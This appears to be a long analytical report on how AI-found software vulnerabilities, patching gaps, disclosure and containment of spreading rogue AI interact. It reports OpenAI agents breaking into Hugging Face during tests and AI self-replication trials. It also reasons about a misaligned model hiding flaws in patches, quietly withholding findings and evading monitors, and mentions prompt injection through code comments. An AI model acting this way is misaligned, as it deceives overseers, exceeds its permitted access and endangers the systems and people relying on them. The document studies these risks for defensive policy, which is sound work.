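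The team is a mix of volunteers and paid developers. It uses AI to group reports with the same cause and to test whether a claimed exploit works, but people make every decision and write or review every patch. Daubois admitted there was still a backlog. A serious report can therefore wait behind dozens of worthless ones, and an attacker who finds the same flaw can exploit it in the meantime.

CIS mentions that cURL and the Internet Bug Bounty, which paid people for finding flaws in widely used software, closed their reward programmes because of the volume of reports. Ending rewards reduces careless reports, but it also removes a reason for skilled people to report what they find.

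### Updates that install themselves

Automatic updates shorten the patch gap more than anything else, because nobody has to remember to install them. Phones and browsers already update themselves. The firm's server could install a security patch overnight instead of waiting for the administrator's next visit.

Updating every machine overnight is risky because a bad update reaches them all too. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, grounding flights and delaying operations in hospitals. A supplier can limit such damage by sending an update to 1% of machines first and watching for problems. But attackers can then see the patch while the other 99% are still waiting for it.

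A malicious update is worse. In March 2021, somebody broke into the server that held PHP's source code and added two changes in the names of well-known maintainers. CNCF's *Compromise of PHP’s development team self-hosted Git server* says the changes would have put a backdoor into every PHP server built from that code. The maintainers noticed them long before the next release, according to the hosting company HostArmada. In May 2026, however, malicious versions of Laravel-Lang, a set of PHP add-ons, were published. The Hacker News reports that an attacker released more than 700 of them within two days, carrying a program that stole passwords and keys.

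A misaligned AI would gain more from controlling a popular update system than from exploiting almost any single flaw, since the machines would install whatever it sent. Signing updates provides little protection if the AI can use the signing key. Companies can require several people to approve a release, and independent parties can rebuild the program from its source code to check that the result matches. Waiting a few days before installing ordinary updates gives others time to spot a malicious one. Waiting is much harder to justify for a security patch, so attackers have a reason to disguise malicious updates as security patches.

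Automatic installation seems right for most offices and homes, where updates often wouldn't be installed otherwise. A power company with its own test equipment can reasonably try a patch there first, if this takes hours rather than weeks.

### Support periods and liability

A router's maker earns nothing from updating a model it sold ten years ago, and buyers rarely ask how long updates will last. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act makes manufacturers responsible for the security of most products that contain software. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will have to provide security updates for at least five years, unless the product is expected to be used for less time. They will also have to turn on automatic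 security updates by default where these are suitable, and keep a list of the software components in each product. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

The component lists should help with the problem of buried software, since a manufacturer will at least know whether its product contains PHP. But most of the rules won't apply to a product on sale before December 2027 unless the maker substantially changes it, and medical devices and cars have separate rules. Five years of support is also short for a router that may be used for twelve. The reporting duty creates a smaller risk, because the authorities will hold details of flaws that have no patch yet, and those details would be very useful to an intruder.

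A revised EU directive on product liability covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets people claim compensation for injury or damaged personal property when a maker fails to supply a security update needed for safety. Companies can't claim under it, so it would not help the accounting firm. Neither law makes the firm pay if it ignores an available patch and an AI then uses its server to attack somebody else. Making owners liable would encourage them to patch, but it would be hard to prove which of thousands of unpatched machines caused a particular loss, and small firms might need insurance they can't afford.

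Large manufacturers can afford the cost of all these duties more easily than small ones. The Cyber Resilience Act gives nonprofit organisations that support open-source software lighter duties and exempts them from its fines. That is fair to volunteers, but it also means the law can't make anyone repair a free program whose maintainers have stopped working on it.

### Paying for repairs

Flaws can go unrepaired when funding covers finding them but not fixing them, as happened with the 2024 audit of PHP. A public grant led to the first sign of the memory weakness, but then too few people had time to repair it. The PHP Foundation (2026) has since won a grant to build a security team from Alpha-Omega, a project that funds open-source security. The foundation says that without funding it could not have had several people working full time on the October repair.

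Much of this help is temporary. *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* (Barron, 2026) announced a short-term post under the same grant for a developer to work through reports of problems that don't count as vulnerabilities but whose fixes would still make PHP sturdier. Reports will keep coming after such a grant ends. Steady payments from the large companies that run on PHP would suit the work better, though each benefits from the patches whether it pays or not.

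Money solves only part of the problem. The foundation blamed the two-year delay partly on disagreement within the team, which has now begun to allow majority decisions. Making that change earlier might have shortened the delay by months at no cost.

### A worm that installed patches

If owners won't patch their machines, someone else could do it for them. An unknown programmer tried this in 2003 with the Welchia worm. Microsoft had released a patch for a serious Windows flaw on 16 July, and the Blaster worm began to exploit the flaw on 11 August. Welchia appeared a week later. It entered machines through the same flaw, installed the patch, and restarted the machines. The programmer had set it to remove itself in 2004.

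To find more machines, Welchia sent out so many test messages that it slowed or blocked whole networks. It disrupted the US Navy and Marine Corps' internal network and Air Canada's check-in system, and it infected cash machines at two banks. It could patch only some language versions of Windows, so on others it added traffic without repairing anything.

A modern AI agent could avoid the worst of this by sending fewer messages, choosing the right patch and checking that the machine still worked afterwards. But it might not be able to tell what the machine was for, and a restart that is harmless on an office computer could stop a pump in a water plant. The owner would see an intruder with full control and have to investigate the break-in as hostile. If friendly break-ins became common, a misaligned AI could disguise its own by installing a few patches.

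Governments have sometimes removed malware from private machines under a court order, which at least makes someone accountable for any damage. In less urgent cases, an internet provider can warn the owner of a vulnerable machine or restrict the machine's connection until the owner patches it. Some owners will ignore the warning, and a restriction can cut off a business whose only fault is being behind on updates. But the provider doesn't have to access the machine, and it can undo a mistake by restoring the connection.

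## Who gains more when AI finds vulnerabilities, attackers or defenders?

Attackers and defenders can run the same search for vulnerabilities. Someone whose model finds one can report it to the program's maintainers or build an exploit, and slow patching leaves plenty of time to use it.

The argument that defenders gain more depends on three premises. Findable flaws must be few enough that fixing them makes the next one harder to find. Defenders must find mostly the same flaws attackers would have found, and they must search first. Long before language models could read code, security researchers were debating whether flaws run out and how often two people find the same one.

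### Do flaws run out?

Rescorla (2005), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, found little sign that they do. He looked at four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0, and saw no statistically significant fall in the rate at which people found flaws as each system aged. He then grouped flaws by the year they had entered the software. Of the four years from 1997 to 2000, only 1999 showed a clear decline. Even a reading of the data that he considered too favourable gave the supply of flaws a half-life of about two and a half years. (Elsewhere in the paper he says three and a half, and his fitted curve implies 2.8.)

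Because Rescorla's data was limited, Ozment and Schechter (2006) studied OpenBSD in *Milk or Wine*. OpenBSD is a security-focused operating system whose developers publish every change they make. The study traced 140 flaws over seven and a half years, of which 87 were already in the code at the start. People found 55 of those 87 in the first three and a half years and 32 in the last four. The decline in discoveries was statistically strong but slow, and the old flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the study to 22 years and added the Firefox browser. Both programs became more secure with time, although newer developers did not necessarily write safer code.

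Neither Rescorla nor Ozment and Schechter could measure how hard people were looking for flaws or how skilled they were. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a 23-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that lets an ordinary user take full control of the machine. It must have entered the code around 2003, in the middle of the period Ozment and Schechter studied. In those years, people were depleting only the supply of flaws they could find with the methods they had. A stronger model can find more in the same code, so defenders have to search it again with each new generation of models.

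Programmers also keep adding flaws. OpenAI found five exploitable flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and three of them were only days old when Google fixed them. Frequent scanning can catch such mistakes early, but AI helps people write more software. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) quotes the researcher Andrew Lohn, who expects "a larger number of more complex products to defend".

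The same paper, which is about organisations that are slow to update their software, assumes that attackers have more flaws available than they can exploit. If so, attackers' limited time has protected many of these organisations. Fixing a tenth of the flaws wouldn't change much for them, but an AI that can attack thousands of machines at once would remove that limit.

### How often do two people find the same flaw?

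The best figures from before AI on how often different people find the same flaw come from RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), which draws on data about more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group collected between 2002 and 2016. Other people found and published 0.87% of the flaws in the group's stock over a 90-day period, about 5.7% in a typical year, and 40% over the whole 14 years.

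If an attacker holds 100 secret flaws and the rest of the world finds 6% of them a year, 94 still work after one year, 73 after five, and 50 after about eleven. Ablon and Bogart also estimated that an exploit survives for 6.9 years on average. If the risk is constant, that implies faster losses of about 13% a year, but even then most of the flaws would still work after a year.

Rescorla showed why this rate matters so much. Publishing a flaw along with its fix lets attackers use it against everyone who hasn't patched. Call the damage from this D. If the finder keeps quiet instead, there is a chance p that attackers find the flaw anyway. They then exploit it in secret for a while, causing damage S, until somebody notices and publishes it, and D follows as well. Publishing therefore reduces the expected damage only if

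p × (S + D) > D.

Publishing is worth it only if secret exploitation does more than one and a half times as much damage as public exploitation when p is 40%, or more than a ninth as much when p is 90%. Rescorla suspected that p was close to zero for most flaws, and concluded that finding and publishing them might not be worthwhile. He made an exception for fixes that reveal nothing about the flaw, and noted that automatic patching would reduce D.

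### The same bug in the inbox twice

Ablon and Bogart thought private groups and public researchers might find few of the same flaws because they look for different kinds and use different techniques. AI could narrow this difference, since both groups now do much of their searching with a few popular models.

Early in 2026, the maintainers of Linux, whose kernel (its core) runs most servers and Android phones, noticed a change in the security reports they received. Willy Tarreau, a developer who reads these reports, said they had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day, most of them correct (quoted in Willison, 2026). He also said that duplicates now arrived every day, which had never happened before. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, reported that different groups were sending in the same flaw within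 the few days it takes to merge a fix (Greg KH, 2026). Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF estimated that roughly 30% of reported Linux security bugs were duplicates (The Register, *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend*).

OpenAI's experience was milder. Its *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that 14 flaws found by the company's tool received public catalogue numbers, and that other people had also reported two of them.

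We can't replace RAND's 5.7% with 30%, because RAND measured the share of a hidden stock of vulnerabilities that other people found, while Robinson counted reports. If fifty people run the same tool on the same file, they will report the same obvious bug fifty times, and we learn little from this about how often others find a subtle flaw that an attacker found some other way and kept secret. Still, duplicates within days would be unlikely if the 90-day overlap were under 1%, so p has probably risen a lot for the flaws that AI finds easily.

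### Easy flaws and hard ones

Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested the overlap directly in *HoF-Bench*. They work at AISLE, and they used 95 real flaws that the company's AI tool had found. They gave ten small or inexpensive models the files containing the flaws and let each model try four times. The best model found 65 of the 95.

When the models also had a short security briefing on each program, all ten found the same 21 flaws and missed the same 11. Eighteen of the 21 were in JavaScript or PHP programs, while nine of the 11 were in C programs. An attacker or an application's owner could therefore use any of these models to find many of the flaws in a typical web application. The result probably overstates how often they would succeed in practice, because the researchers told the models which files to read, typically about 900 lines of code in all.

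A smaller experiment had a very different result. David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, chose six flaws linked to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, all in systems software such as FreeBSD and Linux. Three other models each searched the right files three times per flaw and succeeded in only six of 54 attempts. GPT-5.5 accounted for five of these. The paper attributes the sixth to Claude Opus 4.7, but the model identifier it lists appears to belong to Opus 4, which was a year old by then. The models usually settled too early on a plausible flaw that was not the target. They also had small budgets, whereas Anthropic's search used many more attempts.

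Both results are consistent with the idea that searchers of similar strength find the same easy flaws, while a much stronger one finds flaws that the others miss. A company that scans its code with a cheap model can remove most of the flaws that an attacker with a cheap model would find. The scan gives much less protection against a misaligned AI as capable as Mythos Preview, particularly if the code is in C.

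### When both sides search harder

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In its models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that use undiscovered flaws, further investment by both sides favours attackers when investment is low and defenders once it is high enough.

In a simple example, a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defenders each find any given flaw with probability p, independently of each other. The attacker can use any flaw it finds that the defenders haven't fixed. If the defenders fix a share f of the flaws they find, the attacker has on average 100 × p × (1 − f × p) usable flaws.

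| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if they fix half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

At first, better search mostly helps the attacker, because defenders still miss nearly everything the attacker finds. Once both sides find most of the flaws, few remain that only the attacker knows about. The number of usable flaws peaks at p = 1 ÷ (2f), where p is the share of flaws each side finds and f is the share of their own finds that defenders fix. If defenders fix half or less of what they find, p can never pass this peak, so any improvement in search helps the attacker.

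The middle column therefore applies only if defenders patch the flaws they find. By November 2026, maintainers had fixed only 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, although many of the reports were recent. Based on those numbers, open-source software is in the right-hand column or worse. A company that can repair its own code and update its own servers may be much closer to the middle column. The example also assumes that attackers and defenders search independently. If they tend to find the same flaws, that would help the defenders.

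Patching quickly isn't enough either. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models how the numbers of attackers and flaws change over time. In its numerical example, AI speeds up both attack and defence, and patching becomes so fast that finding flaws is the bottleneck. The number of exploits then grows without limit. In one of the paper's models, the number stays finite only if defenders both find and patch flaws faster than attackers multiply.

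### A lead of six or seven months

Defenders can use a strong model before attackers have anything like it, if its developer restricts access. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in this way through Project Glasswing. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (June 2026) describes the company's Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Most defenders in the programme use GPT-5.5. A smaller group, who must pass stricter verification and accept monitoring, can use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is better at security work and refuses less of it. Security companies can also build GPT-5.5 into their products, so that customers benefit without direct access to the model.

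One early result suggests that defenders can gain a lot from finding a flaw early. GPT-5.5 found a flaw in Firefox during OpenAI's safety tests, and Mozilla patched it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which researchers win money by breaking into popular software. According to OpenAI, five of the six Firefox entries then withdrew. Several teams had presumably built their attacks on the same flaw, so the patch disabled them all. Nobody broke into Firefox at the contest.

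The lead is short, since Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that models anyone can download trail the best ones in cybersecurity by six to seven months. In autumn 2026, maintainers were patching roughly 100 of Anthropic's findings a month. At that rate, they would patch about 650 in six and a half months, or about 15% of the reports that were still open. Six months is much more useful to a company like Mozilla, which can fix hundreds of flaws in its own product in that time.

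The lag can also be shorter on particular tasks. In self-replication tests by Air and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 both succeeded 33% of the time, although GPT-5.4 had a larger model to copy. GPT-5.4 was only about two months old when they published the results.

Whether a lead in AI capability is enough to protect defenders depends on the task. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model designed. Defenders have an easier task in software, since a good patch stops every exploit of that flaw, including those of stronger attackers. The same paper warns that the leader may have little or no advantage when a field approaches its performance ceiling.

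The lag gives no protection against a misaligned system that is itself the most capable model. But before giving the model wider access, its developer can run it on important software and identify many of the flaws that an escaped copy would use, provided the model reports what it finds.

### Who gets in early?

OpenAI wants its defensive tools to reach as many people as possible and argues that a few organisations shouldn't hold them all. But each additional account is another that a criminal, or an AI with a stolen password, could take over. The partner arrangement reduces this risk because an intruder at a customer's office can use only a security product that does a few fixed jobs, and so can't give the model arbitrary instructions.

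A short list of vetted users has the opposite weakness, because the small teams behind many open-source projects may never apply for early access. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard which found that in 94% of the widely used open-source projects it studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year. In OpenAI's Patch the Planet project, engineers from the security company Trail of Bits search for vulnerabilities on behalf of such teams and check every finding by hand before passing it on. In early work on 19 projects, they found hundreds of security issues and merged dozens of patches.

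Defenders can also be slower to use the access they get. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there are no standard ways of assuring the quality of AI tools, which makes them hard to adopt in critical sectors where reliability is essential. Unlike an attacker, a water company has to be sure that a patching agent won't stop its pumps.

### Keeping a finding secret

Based on RAND's figures, a 90-day embargo while maintainers prepared a patch used to carry less than a 1% risk that someone else would publish the flaw first, so keeping it secret was well worthwhile.

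AI has weakened the case for embargoes. In the mailing-list discussion that Kroah-Hartman joined, Clemens Lang of the software company Red Hat said that independent groups using AI were finding the same flaws before the embargo ended. Another participant thought people should treat anything a language model finds as already public. Security Boulevard's *Torvalds Offers Guidance as AI Bug Reports Clog Up Linux Security Workflow* (2026) reports that Linux's security guidance now generally takes this position. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, told people who find a bug with AI that "the chances are somebody else found it too".

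This seems right for an easy flaw that a cheap tool can find in an afternoon. Even so, such a flaw is less dangerous before it becomes public, because an attacker still has to look in the right place and recognise what the model has found. A delay of some weeks still looks worthwhile for the hard flaws in David and Gervais's experiment, where most attempts failed even with the right file open.

### Taking attack material out of training

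A developer can also try to make a model worse at hacking before releasing it. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, which is still above the 33% its predecessor scored.

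Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 points from one model to the next. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. Most of the ability evidently came from elsewhere, probably from general skill at programming and long tasks. A developer can't remove those skills without making the model much less useful.

Moonshot then published the weights, so anyone with enough compute can train the model on the missing material. A criminal group may have the expertise to do this, though a casual user may not. An attacker can also give the model a manual to read while it works, as Guan and colleagues did with published instructions for new flaws. Removing the material has little downside for Moonshot and could stop some careless misuse, but a model that scores 81% is still very capable at hacking.

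### A list worth stealing

When AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them, the unfixed ones form a list of ways into other people's computers. Anthropic's backlog of unresolved reports is an example. Anyone who stole such a list would know about the flaws without needing a capable model to find them.

Something similar happened in 2017, when the WannaCry worm spread using an exploit that the US National Security Agency had reportedly built for its own use and that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published. A misaligned AI inside a company might not need to steal anything if the company let its agents read the files where staff track unfixed flaws.

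Ablon and Bogart describe one view that a government should keep a flaw secret for spying only if it is confident that nobody else will find it. A defender has no reason to keep a flaw secret, so it makes sense to report findings quickly and to search no faster than people can make repairs. OpenAI withholds the details of its attacks until the fixes are out, and Anthropic publishes only hashes, which are useless to a thief. But both companies still have to store the full details, and so do the maintainers, whose email accounts may be much easier to break into.

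### Training the ability you fear

A model that is better at finding flaws is usually better at exploiting them. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the version of GPT-5.5 for defenders, scored 85.6% on the flaw-finding test CyberGym, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5. On the exploitation test ExploitGym, the score rose from 26% to 39.5%. It improved much more at exploiting flaws than at finding them, though CyberGym left less room for improvement. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass ExploitGym when they broke into Hugging Face a month later.

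OpenAI replies that AI is already speeding up the discovery of flaws, and that defenders need these abilities before attackers use them. Moonshot's result supports this, because a model that had never studied the attack material was still good at hacking. The argument is strongest when the attackers are criminals, who will get a comparable model within months whatever OpenAI does, but weaker when the concern is that OpenAI's own model is misaligned, because the extra training then strengthens the attacker directly. A developer could limit this risk by running the specialised model only in isolated environments, where it can read code but can't reach other machines.

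### An AI that leaves a flaw in

A misaligned model that helps repair software could add a flaw to exploit later. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites research on attackers who hide new flaws in patches that look helpful. In that research, attacking this way cost about a thousandth as much as defending against it, and automated defences caught only around 62% of attempts.

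If that rate held for an AI and each attempt were independent, an AI that submitted three hidden flaws would have a 76% chance of getting at least one past the check, but the check would also have a 95% chance of catching at least one. The response to a caught flaw matters more than the detection rate. A maintainer who only rejects the bad patch and asks for another lets the AI try again without consequence. If the maintainer reports it and the developer investigates every other patch the model has written, one caught flaw could expose the rest. But honest models also write bad patches, so most such investigations would find only incompetence.

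A model that finds a flaw and doesn't report it is hard to catch, because it leaves no bad code behind and models often miss flaws anyway. In the AISLE experiment, when a model found a flaw in any of four identical attempts, it missed the same flaw in at least one of the others 62% of the time. One omission is therefore no evidence of bad intent, and a model that deliberately withheld one finding in ten would look much like one that missed flaws by accident.

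Using several models finds more flaws than running one model repeatedly. Simecek and colleagues found that one attempt from each of four models turned up 68 flaws on average, compared with 65 from four attempts by the best single model. Twelve attempts split among three inexpensive models found 70, at about half the cost. A company can check a powerful model this way with weaker ones from other developers, which are less likely to share the powerful model's goals, but they will miss many of the hardest flaws, which a misaligned model would have the most reason to leave unreported.

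Human reviewers, such as those at Trail of Bits, can catch false alarms and bad patches, but they can't review a finding that the model never reports. Formal proofs avoid this problem for the properties they cover. For code without such proofs, it seems wise not to rely on a single model to search a program, write the patch and approve it.

Attackers can manipulate an honest model too, for example by leaving a comment in the code that contains an instruction for any AI reading it to ignore the next function. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* lists this technique, called prompt injection, among the weaknesses of AI defenders.

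### Weaknesses in cryptography

Some vulnerabilities are much harder to fix than a bug in one program. Cryptographic methods keep bank payments private and prove that a software update comes from its maker. If a method is weak, every program that uses it is weak, even if the program's own code has no mistakes. Replacing the method can take years because both ends of each connection have to change.

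According to Digg, The New York Times reported in early December 2026 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, announced no pause. It said that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public, that the companies had restricted access to them, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

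In Rescorla's terms, D is very large here, because attackers could use a published weakness for years while everyone replaces the method. That is a good reason to keep the details secret for longer than usual, but a weaker reason to stop looking for weaknesses. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but argues against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

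Her argument depends on how soon others would find the same weaknesses, and nobody has published a rate for such rediscovery. If others are only months behind, a pause by two American companies would give the people who have to replace the method less warning. If others are many years behind, a pause could delay a dangerous attack for years, but engineers could use that time to replace the method only if they had already been told it was weak.

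## Can compute be taken back once an AI has spread?

If developers' limits, customer checks and patches all fail, copies of a rogue AI could run on other people's machines. No government has had to deal with this yet. The nearest precedent is ordinary malware, which police have remotely deleted from thousands of private computers.

### Deleting a program from somebody else's computer

Early in 2021, hackers used zero-days in Microsoft Exchange, email software that many organisations run on their own servers. They left behind web shells, small programs that let them return and send the server commands. Owners cleaned thousands of computers, but hundreds of web shells remained, according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *Court Authorizes FBI to Remove Web Shells from Compromised Microsoft Exchange Servers* (2021). With a court's permission, the FBI sent a command through each remaining web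 shell that made the server delete the shell. The FBI did this without telling the owners or getting their consent, TechTarget reported in *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers*.

An American warrant usually covers only the court's own district. Since December 2016, a federal rule has let one judge authorise remote access to hacked computers in five or more districts, so the FBI doesn't need a separate warrant for each district.

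The FBI deleted only the web shells. The U.S. Department of Justice warned in *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server* that owners might still have to patch Exchange and expel the hackers from their networks. Until they patched it, a hacker could come back through the same flaw.

A later operation removed PlugX, malware that a group working for the Chinese government had used to steal information from Windows computers. Courthouse News reports that the French security company Sekoia found the server that controlled the infected machines in September 2023, and that French police had taken it over by July 2024. PlugX had a built-in command for deleting itself. The FBI tested the command to make sure it did no other damage, then used it under nine warrants, the last of which expired on 3 January 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's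 *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* reports that the operation cleaned about 4,258 American computers and networks.

The owners learned of the removal from their internet providers. The FBI didn't tell them beforehand because the hackers might have adjusted, according to TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers*. The American operation ended more than 15 months after the server was discovered, and the hackers had been breaking into computers since at least 2014.

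### Copies with no server to seize

Both operations worked because the malware carried out the FBI's commands. A self-contained copy of an AI, with its weights and scaffolding on the machine it runs on, doesn't need outside commands. Defenders might have no control server to seize and no delete command to send, so they would have to get into each machine separately or persuade its owner to wipe it. The copies may also differ, so a removal tool that works on one may fail on another. In FakeCorp, the agent sometimes rewrote its own code.

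In 2014, police and security companies disrupted Gameover Zeus, a criminal network of malware-infected computers that stole bank logins. The computers passed instructions to one another without a central server, and the police and companies interfered with how they found each other. AI copies that work together would also need some way to find each other. Copies that work alone would not have this weakness, but they couldn't share stolen passwords or GPUs.

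A large model is at least harder to hide than PlugX. An administrator who looks can easily notice a 119-gigabyte file and a GPU running at full load. But defenders also have to remove copies faster than the AI makes new ones. If the number of copies doubles every T days, defenders must remove a share 1 − 2^(−1/T) of them each day to keep the number steady. They could instead remove 99% in one coordinated sweep, but the remaining 1% would need fewer than seven doublings to restore the original number.

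| Time for copies to double | Share to remove each day to hold the number steady | Time to recover from a single 99% sweep |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 50% | 7 days |
| 5 days | 13% | 33 days |
| 30 days | 2% | 200 days |

Zhou and Freeman thought that an AI on hijacked household devices might take days to double, so the middle row is a reasonable guess for that case. The calculation assumes that the AI always finds new machines it can break into. If defenders patch each machine as they clean it, growth slows and a sweep gains them more time. The Exchange operation left patching to the owners, which may be too slow against an AI that is still spreading.

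### Suspending accounts and isolating clusters

Compute is easiest to take back in a data centre, where a company owns the machines and has staff on site who can turn them off. If the AI is using its own account or a stolen one, the cloud company can suspend the account and cancel its credentials. If the AI has got out of its virtual machine, the company has to cut the whole cluster's network connections or turn off its power. Turning off the power is more reliable, but it erases whatever was in memory, including evidence of where else the AI had spread.

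The company first has to know which account to suspend. Unusual GPU use can reveal a stolen account, but an account the AI opened itself may look like any small business's. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing a rogue AI by its internet address or with tools that recognise AI-written text. They think this could work if the AI has reached only a few data centres, but could be "effectively impossible" if it runs on home computers.

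Companies may also have to act together. A cloud provider that suspends one account warns the AI's other copies, just as notifying PlugX's victims might have warned the hackers. Several providers would need to share account details within hours and close all the accounts at once. Because they compete with each other and must protect the secrets of thousands of customers, they are unlikely to manage this without an existing agreement.

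Companies have begun to build shutdown tools for agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from MuleSoft, part of Salesforce, that can stop one request, one agent or a company's whole account by blocking the credentials that agents need. MuleSoft says the shutdown works even if the agent tries to evade it. That seems plausible for credentials the product controls, but not for a password the agent found elsewhere.

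After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI began using an AI system to read agents' reasoning and alert staff, who must pause the activity unless they can identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. Pausing by default is sensible because a tired employee at night doesn't have to be certain before acting. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

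A pause rule helps only when the monitor detects something. For its report on the risks of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran its monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. According to Axios, the monitor caught eight of the attacks in all ten runs and missed 20 in every run.

### When does an incident become an emergency?

In July 2025, RAND researchers Somani, Friedman and colleagues found in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that there was no common framework for recognising a loss of control incident and no clear thresholds for when one should trigger an emergency response. Detection depended mostly on AI developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. The researchers warned that containment might fail if an AI gained significant control over resources before anyone detected the danger. They wanted developers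 to write and rehearse escalation procedures, and governments to consider mandatory incident reporting.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026, would require AI companies to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down completely. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* lists the incidents companies would have to report within 15 days, including unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage, sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, and loss of control. The secretary of homeland security could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day.

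The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It covers models that cost more than $100 million in compute to train. An operator that offers such a model to others is covered only if it earned at least $500 million from the model in the previous year. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company hasn't offered to outsiders. OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face two days before the sponsors introduced the bill. The break-in began in a test and mostly involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

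Fifteen days is also a long time, since those agents needed less than 13 hours to gain control of a Hugging Face cluster. Moran has proposed a separate law with a seven-day limit. An order to a developer can't stop copies already running on somebody else's hardware, though it could shut down any that depend on the developer's API.

### Fifty people and a simulated attack

RAND also tested how decision-makers might respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. In the scenario, a cyberattack hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and 26 people died in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attack, had spread worldwide and were taking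 over factories.

Participants' choices depended on whom they blamed. Those who suspected China wanted to prepare for a Chinese move elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, participants wanted China's help in locking down networks before it spread further. They thought doing both at once would be very hard. Such uncertainty about who is responsible is realistic, since four days passed in July between Hugging Face's disclosure of the break-in and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were behind it. Some measures made sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

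When participants decided to shut things down, they had no list of the most vulnerable infrastructure, no settled way to reach the companies that run it, and little idea of what else would fail as a result. In one run, participants pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and data networks they would need to give the orders. Participants also disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would smash equipment needed for the recovery.

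Many participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once the agents had spread so far. The scenario assumed that spread, so their pessimism is little evidence of how likely such spread is. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government principals or staff, and the rest were analysts. The exercise is more useful for identifying missing preparations, most of which would also help against a human attacker.

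### Nuclear explosions at high altitude

In every run, participants looked for ways to attack the AI, and their ideas went as far as electromagnetic pulse weapons. Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist and co-author of the exercise, told Vox that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines in more detail three such options that the United States might be able to carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

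A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the ground produces a pulse that induces high voltages in wires and circuits below. At its peak of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, which could destroy the small components attached to it. But a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth, and large data centres may be among the better-shielded buildings. The pulse might do more damage to the power grid.

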